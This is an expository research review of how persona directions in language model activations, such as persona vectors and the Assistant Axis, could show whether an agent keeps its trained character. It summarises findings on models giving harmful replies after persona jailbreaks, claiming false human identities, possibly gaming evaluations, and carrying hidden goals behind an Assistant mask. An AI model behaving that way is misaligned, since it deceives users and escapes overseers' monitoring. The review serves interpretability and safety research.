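# Comparing a language model's internal persona in chat and in agent settings

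## Personas in chat and in agents

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers build the models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude in two stages. In the first, pre-training, the network learns to continue documents of all kinds, including news articles, novels, forum threads and computer code. To continue a quarrel between two fictional characters well, it needs some representation of what each character wants and how each talks. A pre-trained model can therefore write in the voices of many different speakers, and has no default speaker among them. In the second stage, post-training, developers adjust the network on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", and reinforce replies that are helpful, accurate and harmless. The model then answers as the Assistant unless something in its input leads it to write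 as someone else.

A persona is the character a model acts as, shown by its consistent traits, claims about itself and manner of response. The Assistant is the default persona that post-training gives a chat model. The same persona can behave differently in different settings. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) compares this to a person who writes formally at work and casually to friends but keeps the same values. Persona and situation together predict the behaviour.

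Chat was once the main use of language models, but companies now also run the same models as agents, which Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". It is an open question whether a model working as an agent still has the character that post-training produced in dialogue. This matters in practice because an agent can delete files and send messages.

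### The same task in a chat and in an agent run

Suppose a programmer wants to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the project to newcomers. In a chat window, she pastes the file and asks for a diagram. The model's input is her message, perhaps preceded by a short system prompt (standing instructions from the developer). The model writes one reply, and she copies the diagram into the file herself.

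*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows the same request through Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, which runs on the user's own machine. The software puts a lot of text ahead of the programmer's one-line request: a system message, a list of tools, instructions written for the particular model, rules about which folders the agent may write to, her standing instructions, and a note that gives the current folder and the type of command line. The model first outputs some reasoning and a tool call, which is a structured request to run a command. Here the command is `cat README.md`, which prints the file. Codex runs it, appends the result to the input and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces an ordinary message, such as a note that it has added the diagram she asked for.

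| Part of the input | Plain chat | Agent run |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | None, or a short one | System message, model-specific instructions, permissions, the user's standing instructions |
| Tool definitions | None | Names, descriptions and argument formats for a command line, a planning tool, web search and whatever the user has added |
| Required output format | Free prose | A tool call whose fields match the definition, or a closing message |
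| Tool outputs | None | File contents, error messages, search results |
| Length | A pasted file and a few messages | Grows with each call, and one request can involve hundreds |
| Whom the output addresses | The person asking | Mostly the software that executes it; the person gets the closing message |

Many chat products now search the web or run code, so the two columns are ends of a range.

The last row is a simplification, because Codex labels the note about the current folder as a user message, although no user wrote it. The model therefore receives some user messages from a person and others from a program, and it replies mostly with commands that contain hardly any tone or self-description.

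The harness (or scaffold) is the software and fixed text around an agent: the system prompt, tool definitions, output format, memory, and the loop that returns tool results. A tool output is the text that a tool returns and the harness inserts into the model's context. The context is all the input the model has when it produces the next token. The trajectory is the full sequence of reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs on a task. Compaction replaces a long session history with a summary so that work can continue within the context limit.

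Compaction changes what evidence of the earlier session remains. Before compaction, each new Codex prompt contains the entire previous prompt verbatim, with additions at the end. Afterward, the model works from a condensed replacement. Anthropic says its coding agent, Claude Code, continues with a summary and the five files it opened most recently.

### Activations, directions and projections

Researchers can look for the active persona in the network's internal state as well as in its output. The network is a transformer, which processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, often several thousand long, called activations. Each layer reads from and adds to a running activation vector called the residual stream. Recording this vector halfway up the stack therefore gives the sum of what the lower layers have contributed for a given token.

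A direction is a vector in this space whose presence correlates with, and may cause, some property of the output. The projection is the component of an activation along that direction, and it indicates how strongly the property is present.

Two dimensions are enough to show the arithmetic. Say that the average activation is (5, 2) when a model answers as the Assistant and (1, −1) when it plays other characters. The difference is (4, 3), which has length 5, so the direction at unit length is (0.8, 0.6). To project an activation, multiply it by the direction entry by entry and add:

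- the Assistant average: 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2
- the average of the other characters: 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × (−1) = 0.2
- a token from a chat reply at (3, 4): 2.4 + 2.4 = 4.8
- a token from an agent run at (6, 0): 4.8 + 0 = 4.8
- a later token from the same run at (2, 1): 1.6 + 0.6 = 2.2

The chat token and the first agent token have the same reading, although their activations are far apart, because they differ only at right angles to the direction. The later agent token has a lower reading. The character may have shifted, or it may only be that something else about the text, such as computer code, pushes activations the same way. Steering means changing activations along a direction while the model runs. Adding two units of (0.8, 0.6) to the later token's activation moves it to (3.6, 2.2) and raises its reading from 2.2 to 4.2.

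In real models, most of the variation in activations has little to do with persona. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) built a direction of roughly this kind for three open models, and found that the main dimensions along which personas differ accounted for 19.4% to 33.6% of the variation on ordinary chat replies. The rest probably reflects content and syntax, which are what an agent run changes most.

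### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post from the AI company Anthropic, gives the fullest recent explanation of why a persona should matter. It does not claim the idea is original, as earlier writers had developed it by describing models as "simulators", but it gives the idea a definite form.

On this account pre-training teaches a distribution over personas, including many hypotheses about what the Assistant is like: helpful, rude, manipulative. Post-training then acts as evidence. Each example of the Assistant giving reply *y* to input *x* raises the weight of the hypotheses that predicted *y* and lowers the others. What comes out is still a distribution, so the context at run time goes on narrowing it:

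P(persona | context) ∝ P(context | persona) × P(persona)

The traits of the resulting Assistant strongly influence what the AI system does, and the way to predict the system's behaviour is to ask what the Assistant would do.

*The Persona Selection Model* explicitly limits its claims in several ways, two of which bear on agents. First, it accepts that post-training can teach new abilities. No character in the pre-training text knows Anthropic's syntax for tool calls, so the model learns it later, as a fact about what the Assistant can do. Second, the theory does not require a single coherent Assistant across contexts.

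The evidence comes from generalisation, behaviour and the network's internals, and the evidence from generalisation is the most striking. Researchers who trained models to insert security holes into code found that the models also expressed a wish to harm people, and a model trained to use archaic names for birds went on to claim that the United States has 38 states. Both results make sense if training changes the model's estimate of who is speaking. The same training no longer has this broad effect if the prompt openly asks for insecure code, presumably because the model is then just following instructions. The behavioural evidence includes a Claude model running a vending machine business that told a customer it was wearing a navy blazer. Inside the network, features that represent traits in fictional characters also respond when the Assistant shows those traits, and researchers can produce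 the traits by injecting the features. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) later reported that classifiers could read emotional content from the activations of both base models (models before post-training) and their post-trained versions. That supports the claim that post-training reuses existing representations, but it doesn't show that the Assistant governs behaviour.

In the comments on *The Persona Selection Model*, one reader objected that the theory could also have explained the opposite results. Most insecure code comes from careless but well-meaning programmers, so a model that learned to write it and stayed benign would also have seemed to confirm the theory. A co-author replied that the training examples looked deliberate rather than careless, and that the theory could not have explained the opposite result in the bird case. The reader conceded that the bird case was harder to explain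 away, but did not concede the general point. That point seems right, since the theory has done more to explain findings after the fact than to predict them. Marks and colleagues also caution that the internal evidence may be skewed, because representations left over from pre-training may be easier to interpret, and researchers would then find them more often than their importance warrants.

Nor do Marks and colleagues claim that the Assistant explains everything. They set out a range of views on whether goal-directed behaviour comes from the Assistant or from somewhere else:

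- **Operating system.** The network is a neutral simulator, and any goals belong to the characters it simulates.
- **Router.** Post-training has added a simple mechanism that chooses which persona to run. It might, for instance, swap characters whenever a user seems bored, and so pursue engagement although no character has that aim.
- **Shoggoth.** The network itself has goals, possibly alien ones, and wears the Assistant as a mask. (A shoggoth is a monster from horror fiction.)
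- **Actor.** A second persona plays the Assistant, faithfully or not.
- **Narrative.** The network simulates a whole story, and the story may corrupt a character who never planned to change.

When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without any dialogue formatting, it continued the text as metadata in a programming notebook, which is hard to reconcile with a network that pursues its own goals everywhere. But post-training also changed more than how the model writes the Assistant's turns. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a *user's* message about a coin flip, 88% of the time it wrote the outcome that led to a task it prefers, and only 1% of the time did it write the outcome that led to a harmful task. The base model showed no such preference.

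### What each view implies for an agent run

Marks and colleagues do not work these views through for a comparison of chat with agent runs, but each has consequences for one.

Under the core theory, the agent format alone should change the persona little if developers used similar tools in post-training, because the model has already learned that the Assistant makes tool calls. The rest of the trajectory can change it more, because it keeps adding evidence about who is writing, and the model itself produces much of that evidence. Suppose a model starts with 95% of its weight on a careful Assistant and 5% on a careless one, and that each of five items in the history (such as a skipped check or a sloppy patch) is twice as likely to come from the careless one. If the items count independently, the odds on carelessness rise from 1:19 to 32:19, or about 63%. Marks and colleagues explain many-shot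 jailbreaks in the same way, arguing that a prompt full of examples in which the Assistant complies with harmful requests is overwhelming evidence that it complies.

Under the operating-system view, a change in the agent's goals should also appear as a change in some persona, and so in principle in the activations. The view also allows for the model to lapse out of character. For example, when a user sent Claude Opus 4.5 only the placeholder text `{prompt}`, it continued what looked like a Python script instead of answering as the Assistant. Agent contexts are full of code and logs, which could prompt similar lapses, but a harness marks them as tool outputs, which should make such lapses rarer.

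If the model works like a router, its persona would more likely change suddenly than gradually, perhaps as soon as tool definitions appear, and steering might have to continue throughout the run to maintain the original character. Under the narrative view, the change might come late in a long task. If the model is an unfaithful actor, the persona reading is hard to predict because two personas would be present at once. The shoggoth view is the most troublesome for anyone who relies on persona readings, because the projection could stay at its chat level while the agent worked towards something else. Steering towards the Assistant might then restore the Assistant's manner without changing the agent's goal.

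Training may also change which of these views fits best. Marks and colleagues expect that much larger post-training could produce goals outside any persona, although they had not noticed their theory weakening during 2025. *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* goes further and calls persona theory an incomplete model of how AI already behaves. One commenter on the original post expected heavy training on agent tasks to distort the Assistant until it no longer resembled any character in the pre-training text. If that is right, a direction built from familiar characters could miss the change.

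### The two questions, and why behaviour cannot settle the first

Does the model's internal persona differ between chat and agent settings? If so, does steering along a persona direction restore the trained character?

Watching what agents do may not be enough to answer the first question, because the same behavior can have different internal causes. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that developers have trained to deny knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could simulate a well-informed character who lies, or switch to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020 and who honestly doesn't know. Its answers would be the same in both cases. A reply in the comments on their post makes the same point about agents, that power-seeking or gaming an evaluation could come from a persona or from something outside any persona.

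*R²A* (2026) offers notation that makes the difficulty plain. It splits behaviour into persona selection, which character the context calls up, and persona realisation, what that character then does. With *x* for the task and context, *p* for any persona instructions, *z* for the persona and *τ* for the output:

π(τ | x, p) = ∫ q(z | x, p) P(τ | x, z) dz

An observer of behaviour sees only the left-hand side. For example, a model might admit when it is guessing about a project's architecture in 90% of chats but only 66% of agent runs. Selection could have changed, with 70% of the weight remaining on an Assistant that admits it 90% of the time and 30% moving to a careless character that does so 10% of the time, which gives 0.63 + 0.03 = 0.66. Or selection could be unchanged, and the same Assistant could do worse in a long context. The second explanation is quite plausible, because Anthropic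 reports that models recall information less accurately as their context fills up.

Reading the model's activations might distinguish the two explanations, since only the first involves a change of character. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) argues that the Assistant is distinct in a model's internal representations as well as in its behaviour, which is some reason to expect that the persona can be detected in the activations.

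## How persona directions are found in a model's activations

To compare activations from a chat and an agent run, researchers first need a direction to measure them along. They usually find it by subtracting one average activation from another, as in the two-dimensional example above. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) automates this with a procedure that needs little more than a trait's name and description. Most of the work below adapts that procedure.

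### From a trait description to a persona vector

A persona vector is a direction for a single trait, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The procedure has four steps:

1. A researcher describes the trait in a sentence or two. From the description, a strong language model writes pairs of opposed system prompts, a set of questions on which the trait could show, and instructions for a judge.
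2. The target model answers the questions under prompts that command the trait, and again under prompts that command its opposite.
3. Another language model acts as the judge and scores each answer from 0 (the trait is absent) to 100. Answers that do not show what their prompt asked for drop out.
4. For each remaining answer, the researcher averages the residual stream over the answer's tokens at one layer. The persona vector at that layer is the mean over the answers with the trait minus the mean over the opposed answers.

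Lu and colleagues later reused the procedure for 240 traits, with blunt opposed prompts. For impoliteness, for example, one prompt tells the model to be harsh and not to soften its language, while the other tells it to stay polite even when it gives its true opinion.

Both sets of answers respond to the same questions, so the questions' effect on the activations largely cancels in the subtraction. The filter is needed because chat models often don't follow such instructions. If a model refuses to be cruel, its answer reflects the ordinary Assistant persona, and counting it among the cruel answers would move the two averages closer together.

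Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, give a worked case for altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 50 moral dilemmas about matters such as charitable giving and helping coworkers. Five altruistic and five non-altruistic prefixes, each applied to all 50 dilemmas, gave 500 prompts. GPT-4.1-mini then rated the answers, and Sun and Zhang kept a pair only if the altruistic answer scored at least 50 and its counterpart less than 50. With *P* and *N* for the mean activations of the two answers in a pair, and *S* for the set of pairs that passed, the vector is

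x = (1/|S|) Σ (Pᵢ − Nᵢ)

They computed this for each of the model's 28 layers and worked mainly with layer 20, where the effects were stable and easy to interpret.

The filter varies between studies. Lu and colleagues kept a trait only if at least ten pairs of answers had scores 50 or more points apart. A pair with scores of 60 and 45 passes Sun and Zhang's filter but would not count towards that minimum. Two vectors with the same name can therefore come from answer pairs with different score gaps.

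Chen and colleagues extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy, hallucination (making things up), optimism, impoliteness, apathy and humour in two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) notes that persona vectors are not at right angles to one another, and that several of them shift together when developers train a model further. A higher reading for evil may therefore partly reflect a change in a related trait.

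### What a reading along a persona vector predicts

Researchers read the model's activations either at the last token of the prompt or averaged over the reply. At the last prompt token, the model has processed its instructions and the question but has written nothing. Chen and colleagues used this position to forecast the trait in the reply, and in an agent such a reading could warn of the trait before the model runs a command. The average over the reply reflects what the model has just written.

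The correlation between the early reading and the reply is easy to overrate, because the trait varies in these experiments mostly with how much of it the system prompt asks for. Across prompts that range from "be cruel" to "be kind", a projection could track the replies well just by reflecting the instruction. A stricter test compares replies to prompts of one type, where the instructions are equally strong and only the model's own inclination differs. Nobody instructs a coding agent to be careless, so agent runs are closer to the conditions of the stricter test.

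*Neural Transparency* (2025) tested whether persona readings rise with the level of a trait that the system prompt requests. For each trait, a Claude Haiku model wrote five system prompts at each of five levels, and the researchers regressed the readings on those levels. The readings generally rose with the level, but the relationship was notably weak for hallucination, which *Neural Transparency* attributes to the complexity of the behaviour. This is a problem for monitoring agents, because an agent might invent a result. Comparing readings with what the prompt requested is also easier, and tells us less, than comparing them with what the model went on to do.

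Sun and Zhang averaged over replies instead. They had the model play six economic games, with 50 replies per game under each of eleven conditions: five altruistic prefixes, five selfish ones and no prefix. Within each game, altruistic prefixes produced higher ratings from the judge and higher projections, while selfish prefixes gave roughly the same readings as no prefix. The model may be selfish by default, or altruism and selfishness may not be opposite ends of one line inside the network, in which case a low altruism reading would be little evidence about selfishness. Steering gives some support to the second explanation. Moderate steering against altruism made the model only slightly more self-interested, and stronger steering increased what it offered in two of the games.

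Their most relevant finding for agents is that steering can change what the model says more than what it chooses. In the Dictator Game, where the model decides how much of $100 to give away, steering towards altruism raised the average gift from $15 to as much as $55, so the vector does affect decisions. But in a game about making amends for an earlier wrong, the strongest steering tripled the altruism rating while raising the sum offered by only half. With a vector for forgiveness, the rating and the sum moved in opposite directions in several games. The model wrote at length about rebuilding confidence, then sent its partner a cautious $30 or so, and the judge rated this as highly forgiving. A direction built from judged prose may therefore capture how a character talks better than how it acts, which matters for agents because most of their output is action.

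Some directions are useful indirectly, because what they respond to changes with the persona. Beckmann and Butlin describe work by Gilg and colleagues on a direction for how much a model likes a task. When the model is the default Assistant, the reading is high for creative writing and low for writing a phishing email. When the model takes on an evil persona, the reading for phishing is high. The direction still measures how much the model likes a task, but the preferences are those of the active persona.

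### From single traits to the Assistant Axis

With persona vectors, researchers must decide in advance which trait to look for. A measure of overall distance from the Assistant would be more useful for detecting changes in an agent that nobody thought to name, which might also occur. Lu and colleagues built such a measure by collecting whole characters rather than traits, using three open models: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

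With help from Claude Sonnet 4, the researchers listed 275 roles, from *gamer* and *analyst* to *oracle* and *hive*, and obtained five system prompts for each. They also wrote 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as how one views people who take credit for others' work. Each model answered every question under all five prompts for each role, giving 1,200 responses per role and 330,000 per model. For the default Assistant, they collected another 1,200 responses to the same questions, using either no system prompt or one of four neutral ones, such as an instruction to respond as itself.

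A judge model sorted the role responses into three groups. In the first, the model fully played the role and never mentioned being an AI. In the second, it still identified as an AI but showed some of the role's attributes, and in the third it did not take on the role. Lu and colleagues discarded the third group. For each role, they averaged the middle-layer activations over response tokens separately for each remaining group with at least ten responses. One role could therefore yield two vectors, such as "fully robot" and "somewhat robot". This produced between 377 and 463 role vectors per model.

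They used principal component analysis to find structure in these vectors. The method finds the direction along which the vectors spread out most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for as much of the remaining spread as possible, and so on. It took four components to explain 70% of the variance among roles in Gemma, eight in Qwen and nineteen in Llama.

The first component has roles such as *bard*, *ghost* and *leviathan* at one end and *evaluator*, *reviewer* and *consultant* at the other, and it is much the same in all three models. Each model has its own activation space, so vectors from different models cannot be compared directly. Lu and colleagues instead measured each role's cosine similarity with the component (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) and correlated these values between models. The correlation was above 0.92 for every pair of models. Later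 components are less similar across models. On the third, Qwen and Llama correlate at 0.56, and Gemma barely correlates with either.

On a scale where the most extreme roles are at 0 and 1, the default Assistant was only 0.03 from one end of the first component, but at least 0.27 from either end of each of the next nine. So the main way characters differ inside these models is roughly how much they resemble the Assistant.

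Lu and colleagues nevertheless did not define the Assistant Axis as the first component. They defined it as a simple difference, computed at each layer:

Assistant Axis = mean activation of the default Assistant − mean of all fully role-played vectors

They chose the difference because the first component might represent something else in another model, whereas the difference always points towards that model's default. In the three models they studied, the two definitions give similar directions, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer and above 0.60 at every layer. These values are high for vectors with thousands of entries, since two random ones would be nearly at right angles. But a similarity of 0.71 still corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so up to about half of the axis's squared length at the middle layer may lie outside the first component.

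A low projection on the axis means that the model is far from the Assistant, but it doesn't identify which character the model has adopted, because the other end of the axis is an average over hundreds of characters who have little in common beyond not being the Assistant. Lu and colleagues demonstrated this with two-turn conversations, in which they gave the model a role and a harmless question in the first turn and a harmful request in the second. The projection in the first turn correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with the rate of harmful replies in the second. Responses near the Assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful replies. Further away, the rate depended on the role. For example, *angel* and *demon* are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. A drop in an agent's projection would therefore be a reason to look closer, and trait vectors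 could help identify what had replaced the Assistant.

One weakness of this construction is that the two sets of responses differ in more than character, because only the role responses follow an instruction to play someone. The neutral system prompts rule out the presence of a system prompt as the explanation, but the axis could still partly encode being told to play a role.

### Steering along the axis

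To test whether the axis influences the persona or only correlates with it, Lu and colleagues steered along it at a middle layer, at every token, and observed what the models claimed to be. They gave each model one of 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as *researcher*, *debugger* or *lawyer*, and asked it a question such as "Who are you?" or "Where did you come from?". Unsteered models usually accept such a role and still describe themselves as AI.

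Steering away from the Assistant made all three models more likely to stop identifying as an AI. When Qwen was given the role of a debugger and asked its name, it normally said it was Qwen, a language model. With steering, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with more than a decade of experience. Gemma seldom claimed to be human and usually took on nonhuman identities, while Llama took on human and nonhuman identities about equally often. Very strong steering tended to make the models write mystical, theatrical prose. Steering toward the Assistant made them less likely to follow prompts that use a persona to extract harmful answers, which fits the same interpretation.

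These results are good evidence that the axis affects which character the model presents in conversation. However, they cover only self-description and prose answers, so they do not show whether pushing a model along the axis would change how it edits files or runs tests.

### Where the directions come from

The persona selection model implies that these directions exist before post-training begins, and two studies have looked for them there.

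Lu and colleagues used the axis from post-trained Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B to steer the corresponding base models. Because base models don't take instructions, the researchers gave them the start of a sentence to complete, such as "My job is to" or "I would describe myself as", and collected 400 completions at each steering strength. Steering towards the Assistant made the speaker more often a therapist or consultant and less often someone with a religious purpose. Self-descriptions included more words like *friendly* and *helpful*. The axis thus seems to build on helpful human types already present in the base models, with the association to AI added later.

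They also repeated the principal component analysis on base Gemma. Its first component had a cosine similarity of 0.93 with that of the post-trained model, and the vectors for individual roles had similarities above 0.99. Because the base model was processing responses that the post-trained model had written, these figures show that both models represent the same text similarly, but not that the base model would have produced those characters by itself.

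In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by extracting vectors from text that the base model wrote. They used 17 checkpoints from the pre-training of OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers publish these intermediate versions. Instead of a system prompt, they gave the model a description of a third person ("Alex operates with intent to cause harm...") and asked what Alex would do, for example, on finding a neighbour's wallet. The judge checked for coherence as well as the trait, because early checkpoints often produce nonsense.

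Usable persona vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pre-training. They may have existed even sooner, but the method only works once a model can write intelligible text. Steering with the evil vector reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while humour was barely steerable by the end. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions, but they still shifted the behaviour of the fully post-trained model. Two directions can therefore be far apart geometrically and produce recognizably the same trait, so a difference between a direction extracted from chats and one extracted from agent runs would not by itself show that the traits differ.

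The same work contains a small test of whether a vector transfers between kinds of text. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted separate vectors for the evil trait from character descriptions, dialogues and narration, and applied each to all three. Without steering, evil ratings averaged below 2 out of 100.

| Source of the vector | Increase on descriptions | Increase on dialogues | Increase on narration |
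|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 11.2 | 21.5 | 6.7 |
| Dialogues | 8.8 | 18.8 | 3.7 |
| Narration | 7.7 | 25.5 | 5.8 |

Most of the combinations worked. The weakest was the dialogue vector on narration, where the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.064). The type of text the model was writing mattered more than the source of the vector. The size of a steering effect in conversation therefore does not reliably predict its size in other kinds of text, even when no tool calls are involved.

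Repeating the experiment on Apertus-8B, a multilingual open model, gave broadly similar results. Vectors were available from its earliest published checkpoint, 1.4% of the way through training. But evil vectors from checkpoints before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the post-trained model.

### What sparse features add

The Assistant Axis reduces a character to one number. A sparse autoencoder, a separate network, gives more detail. It learns a large dictionary of directions and represents each activation as a sum of a few of them. Each direction, called a feature, can be off or active to some degree, and many features correspond to concepts people can recognize.

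In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) applied this method to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small chat model. They collected 42,500 short generations in which the model answered emotional messages as the Assistant, answered them in one of four roles (a janitor in a CD store, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog named Poppy), or wrote a story about a character. They looked for features at the tokens between turns and at the words "you" and "I", in an early, a middle and a late layer. To learn what each feature does, they steered the model with it in both directions and had a judge model describe the change.

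After filtering, 15 features across the three layers made the model behave more like the Assistant. Some affect its identity, for example by making a character mention that it is a language model. Others replace the character with an Assistant who comments on how to play the part. Six introduce typical Assistant traits, such as validating the user's feelings or offering further help. On average, these six were active in 81.8% of the Assistant samples and 56.6% of the role-play samples. In stories, they were active in at most 2.2% of samples. The feature for validating feelings was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the Assistant and for every role, including the dog.

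A model playing a role therefore seems to keep much of the Assistant persona and add two things to it. The first is content specific to the role, which builds up in the later layers. The second is what Danilov and colleagues call Immersive Simulation Mode, a state in which the model writes as a character rather than about one. One feature linked to this state was active in 4.3% of Assistant samples, 45% of teacher samples, and nearly all samples from the other three roles.

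The contrast with stories calls for some caution because the feature filter guarantees part of it. Danilov and colleagues removed features whose activity was spread too evenly over the Assistant, the four roles and the stories. Under their entropy formula, a feature that is always active for the Assistant and all four roles can pass only if it appears in fewer than about one story in six. The filter does not explain why steering with the trait features had so little effect on story characters, and it does not guarantee the overlap between the Assistant and the roles. A replication on Llama-3.1-8B using a different set of autoencoders found a similar pattern, with features for the Assistant's traits and identity active in 74.2% of Assistant samples and 56.4% of role-play samples.

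This makes the Assistant Axis harder to interpret. The axis contrasts the default Assistant with fully played roles, so it presumably mixes losing Assistant traits with becoming immersed in a role, and either could cause the same drop in projection. Features could in principle separate the two, but the ones found so far come from emotional exchanges. A coding agent rarely has reason to comfort anyone, so if the comforting feature stayed inactive throughout a run, that would be weak evidence that the model had left the Assistant persona.

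### What the directions have in common

Nearly all these directions come from short, chat-style answers to a person's question or remark, while the base-model vectors come from short prose continuations. None of the averages include tool calls, tool outputs or the later stages of a long task. Most of the directions also depend on a language model to judge from the wording which answers show the trait.

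The method requires access to a model's internals, so in practice it has mostly been used on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Beckmann and Butlin mention one exception, a "toxic" persona direction that Wang and colleagues (2025) found in OpenAI's GPT-4o. The three models behind the Assistant Axis are all dense, meaning that they use every parameter to process every token. Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The three models also did not reason before answering, because two were not trained to and Lu and colleagues switched off Qwen's thinking mode. An agent's trajectory does include reasoning, but Lu and colleagues used no reasoning text to define the axis.

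## What a fair comparison of chat and agent activations requires

A fair comparison has to separate a change in persona from other causes of a different reading. Suppose a researcher projects activations from an agent run onto the Assistant Axis, which comes entirely from chat answers, and the reading is lower than in chat. The model may have moved away from the Assistant, or the run's shell commands and file listings may have lowered the reading. The axis may even stop tracking the same property once tool outputs fill the context. The comparison also has to allow for the persona changing while the reading stays the same.

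### How content and format move the reading

On ordinary chat replies, the persona dimensions that Lu and colleagues found account for about a third of the variation in activations at most, and much of the rest is probably content and syntax. This would be harmless if content and syntax only moved activations at right angles to the axis, but nothing in the way the axis is computed guarantees that. Write an activation as the sum of a persona part *p* and a text part *t*. Its projection on a unit direction *v* is then

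p · v + t · v

and a switch from prose to code can change the second term while *p* stays the same.

The latest user message alone predicts much of the reading. Lu and colleagues represented the meaning of 15,000 user messages as vectors and used these to predict where the model's next reply would fall on the axis. The messages explained 53% to 77% of the variance in position, but only about 10% of the variance in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Some of this is probably a real effect on the persona, since an emotional plea can draw a model out of its usual character, but the regression doesn't measure how much. In an agent run, the latest input is usually a tool output, so the reading might vary with what the last command printed.

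Format can have an even cruder effect, as research on whether models recognise tests shows. Several groups trained probes (simple classifiers that take activations as input) to tell benchmark questions from users' chat messages, and took the probes' accuracy as evidence that models recognise when they are being tested. But benchmark questions, unlike chat messages, come in rigid templates such as multiple choice. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) varied a prompt's format separately from whether it came from a benchmark, using Llama-3.1-8B. One set of prompts contained real user messages that another model had rewritten as benchmark items. Another contained opening lines from a dialogue test, which look like casual talk. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as a test.

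| Probe | Benchmark questions | Dialogue-test lines | User messages | User messages in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on benchmarks against chat | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Trained on all four sets | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The first probe relied almost entirely on layout. Devbunova had matched the lengths of the benchmark questions and user messages, so length was not the cause. Rewriting the user messages in a formal academic tone also had almost no effect.

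The second row is less reassuring than it looks, because the probe was tested on prompts from the same four datasets it was trained on and may have learned to recognise the datasets. One could also argue that a question with four lettered options is test-like, whoever first asked it, so the 94.5% is not clearly a mistake. Still, the experiment shows that changing the layout alone can move a reading from one end of a scale to the other.

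Subtracting the average activation in chats from the average in agent runs would be the same mistake. The resulting direction would separate the two settings almost perfectly, but it might reflect only differences in format. The Assistant Axis is safer because both of its averages come from chat answers to the same questions. Format may still affect it somewhat, since the Assistant's answers probably contain more headings and lists than the answers the model gives when it plays a ghost or a pirate.

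### Which tokens to read

Lu and colleagues average their readings over all the tokens of a reply. In chat these are mostly prose. An agent's output also includes reasoning and tool calls, and between its outputs come tool results, which the model reads but did not write. A different mix of token types can change the average even if the reading for each type stays the same. If prose tokens always read 9 on some axis and code tokens always read 5, a chat reply that is 90% prose and 10% code averages 8.6, while an agent run that is 20% prose and 80% code averages 5.8. The simplest remedy is to report each type separately and compare prose with prose.

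Whether to include tool outputs is a harder question. Beckmann and Butlin ran a small, relevant experiment on Qwen 3 32B, using a conversation that gradually leads the model to claim it is conscious (they call this persona Aura). They compared the unmodified model with one whose activations they capped while it wrote its replies, pushing them back towards the Assistant whenever the projection fell below a floor. They did not intervene while the model processed the user's messages.

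During the replies, the uncapped model drifted towards Aura while the capped one stayed near the Assistant, as expected. During the user's messages, the two sets of readings were nearly identical throughout, so they hardly depended on which persona was writing the replies. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that while the model reads a user's message, it uses the axis to represent the user rather than its own persona.

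If tool outputs work the same way, a reading on them would mostly reflect the text of the file or web page, or perhaps its author. An agent that opened a log full of angry customer complaints could show a low projection on those tokens and still write its next command as the ordinary Assistant. Averaging over the whole trajectory would make this worse, since tool outputs often take up most of it. However, the experiment covered only one conversation in one model and involved no tools. A model may well process a tool result differently from a person's message, since the result continues the model's own action. For now, it is sensible to leave tool outputs out of the main reading and report them separately.

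A second experiment suggests how the persona persists through these stretches of other people's text. A transformer stores vectors for every token it has processed, and later tokens draw on them through attention. Beckmann and Butlin took a finished Aura conversation and, without changing the text, edited only the stored vectors for the model's own past tokens, shifting them by about 15% along the Assistant Axis in layers 32 to 47. When they then asked "who are you?" ten times, the unedited model always called itself a ghost in the machine, and the edited model always called itself a language model. Over twelve further questions, a judge's score for Aura-like answers fell from 5.5 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9.

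So the model rebuilds its persona at least partly from its own earlier tokens, which is a good reason to take the main reading on those tokens. It is also a reason to take separate readings before and after compaction, because compaction discards both the agent's earlier text and the stored vectors for it. The model then has to rebuild its persona from the summary. Beckmann and Butlin acknowledge that both experiments are preliminary.

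Even on the model's own tokens, a low reading may only mean that the trait was irrelevant to that token. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) extracted directions for 171 emotions from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that they track whichever emotion is relevant to the text at that point. It did not find persistent activity that represents a lasting emotional state of the Assistant, although the model can keep track of such a state by attending to earlier tokens. Persona directions may behave the same way. If they do, a reading taken on a file path in the middle of a command will be weak evidence about the character that issued the command.

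One way around this is to read activations at a fixed position. Sofroniew and colleagues often used the colon after the word "Assistant", just before the reply begins, and readings there predicted those on the reply. The equivalent in agent runs is the marker that opens each of the model's turns. This token is the same in chat and in an agent run, so any difference in its activation must come from the context before it.

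### Whether the direction keeps its meaning

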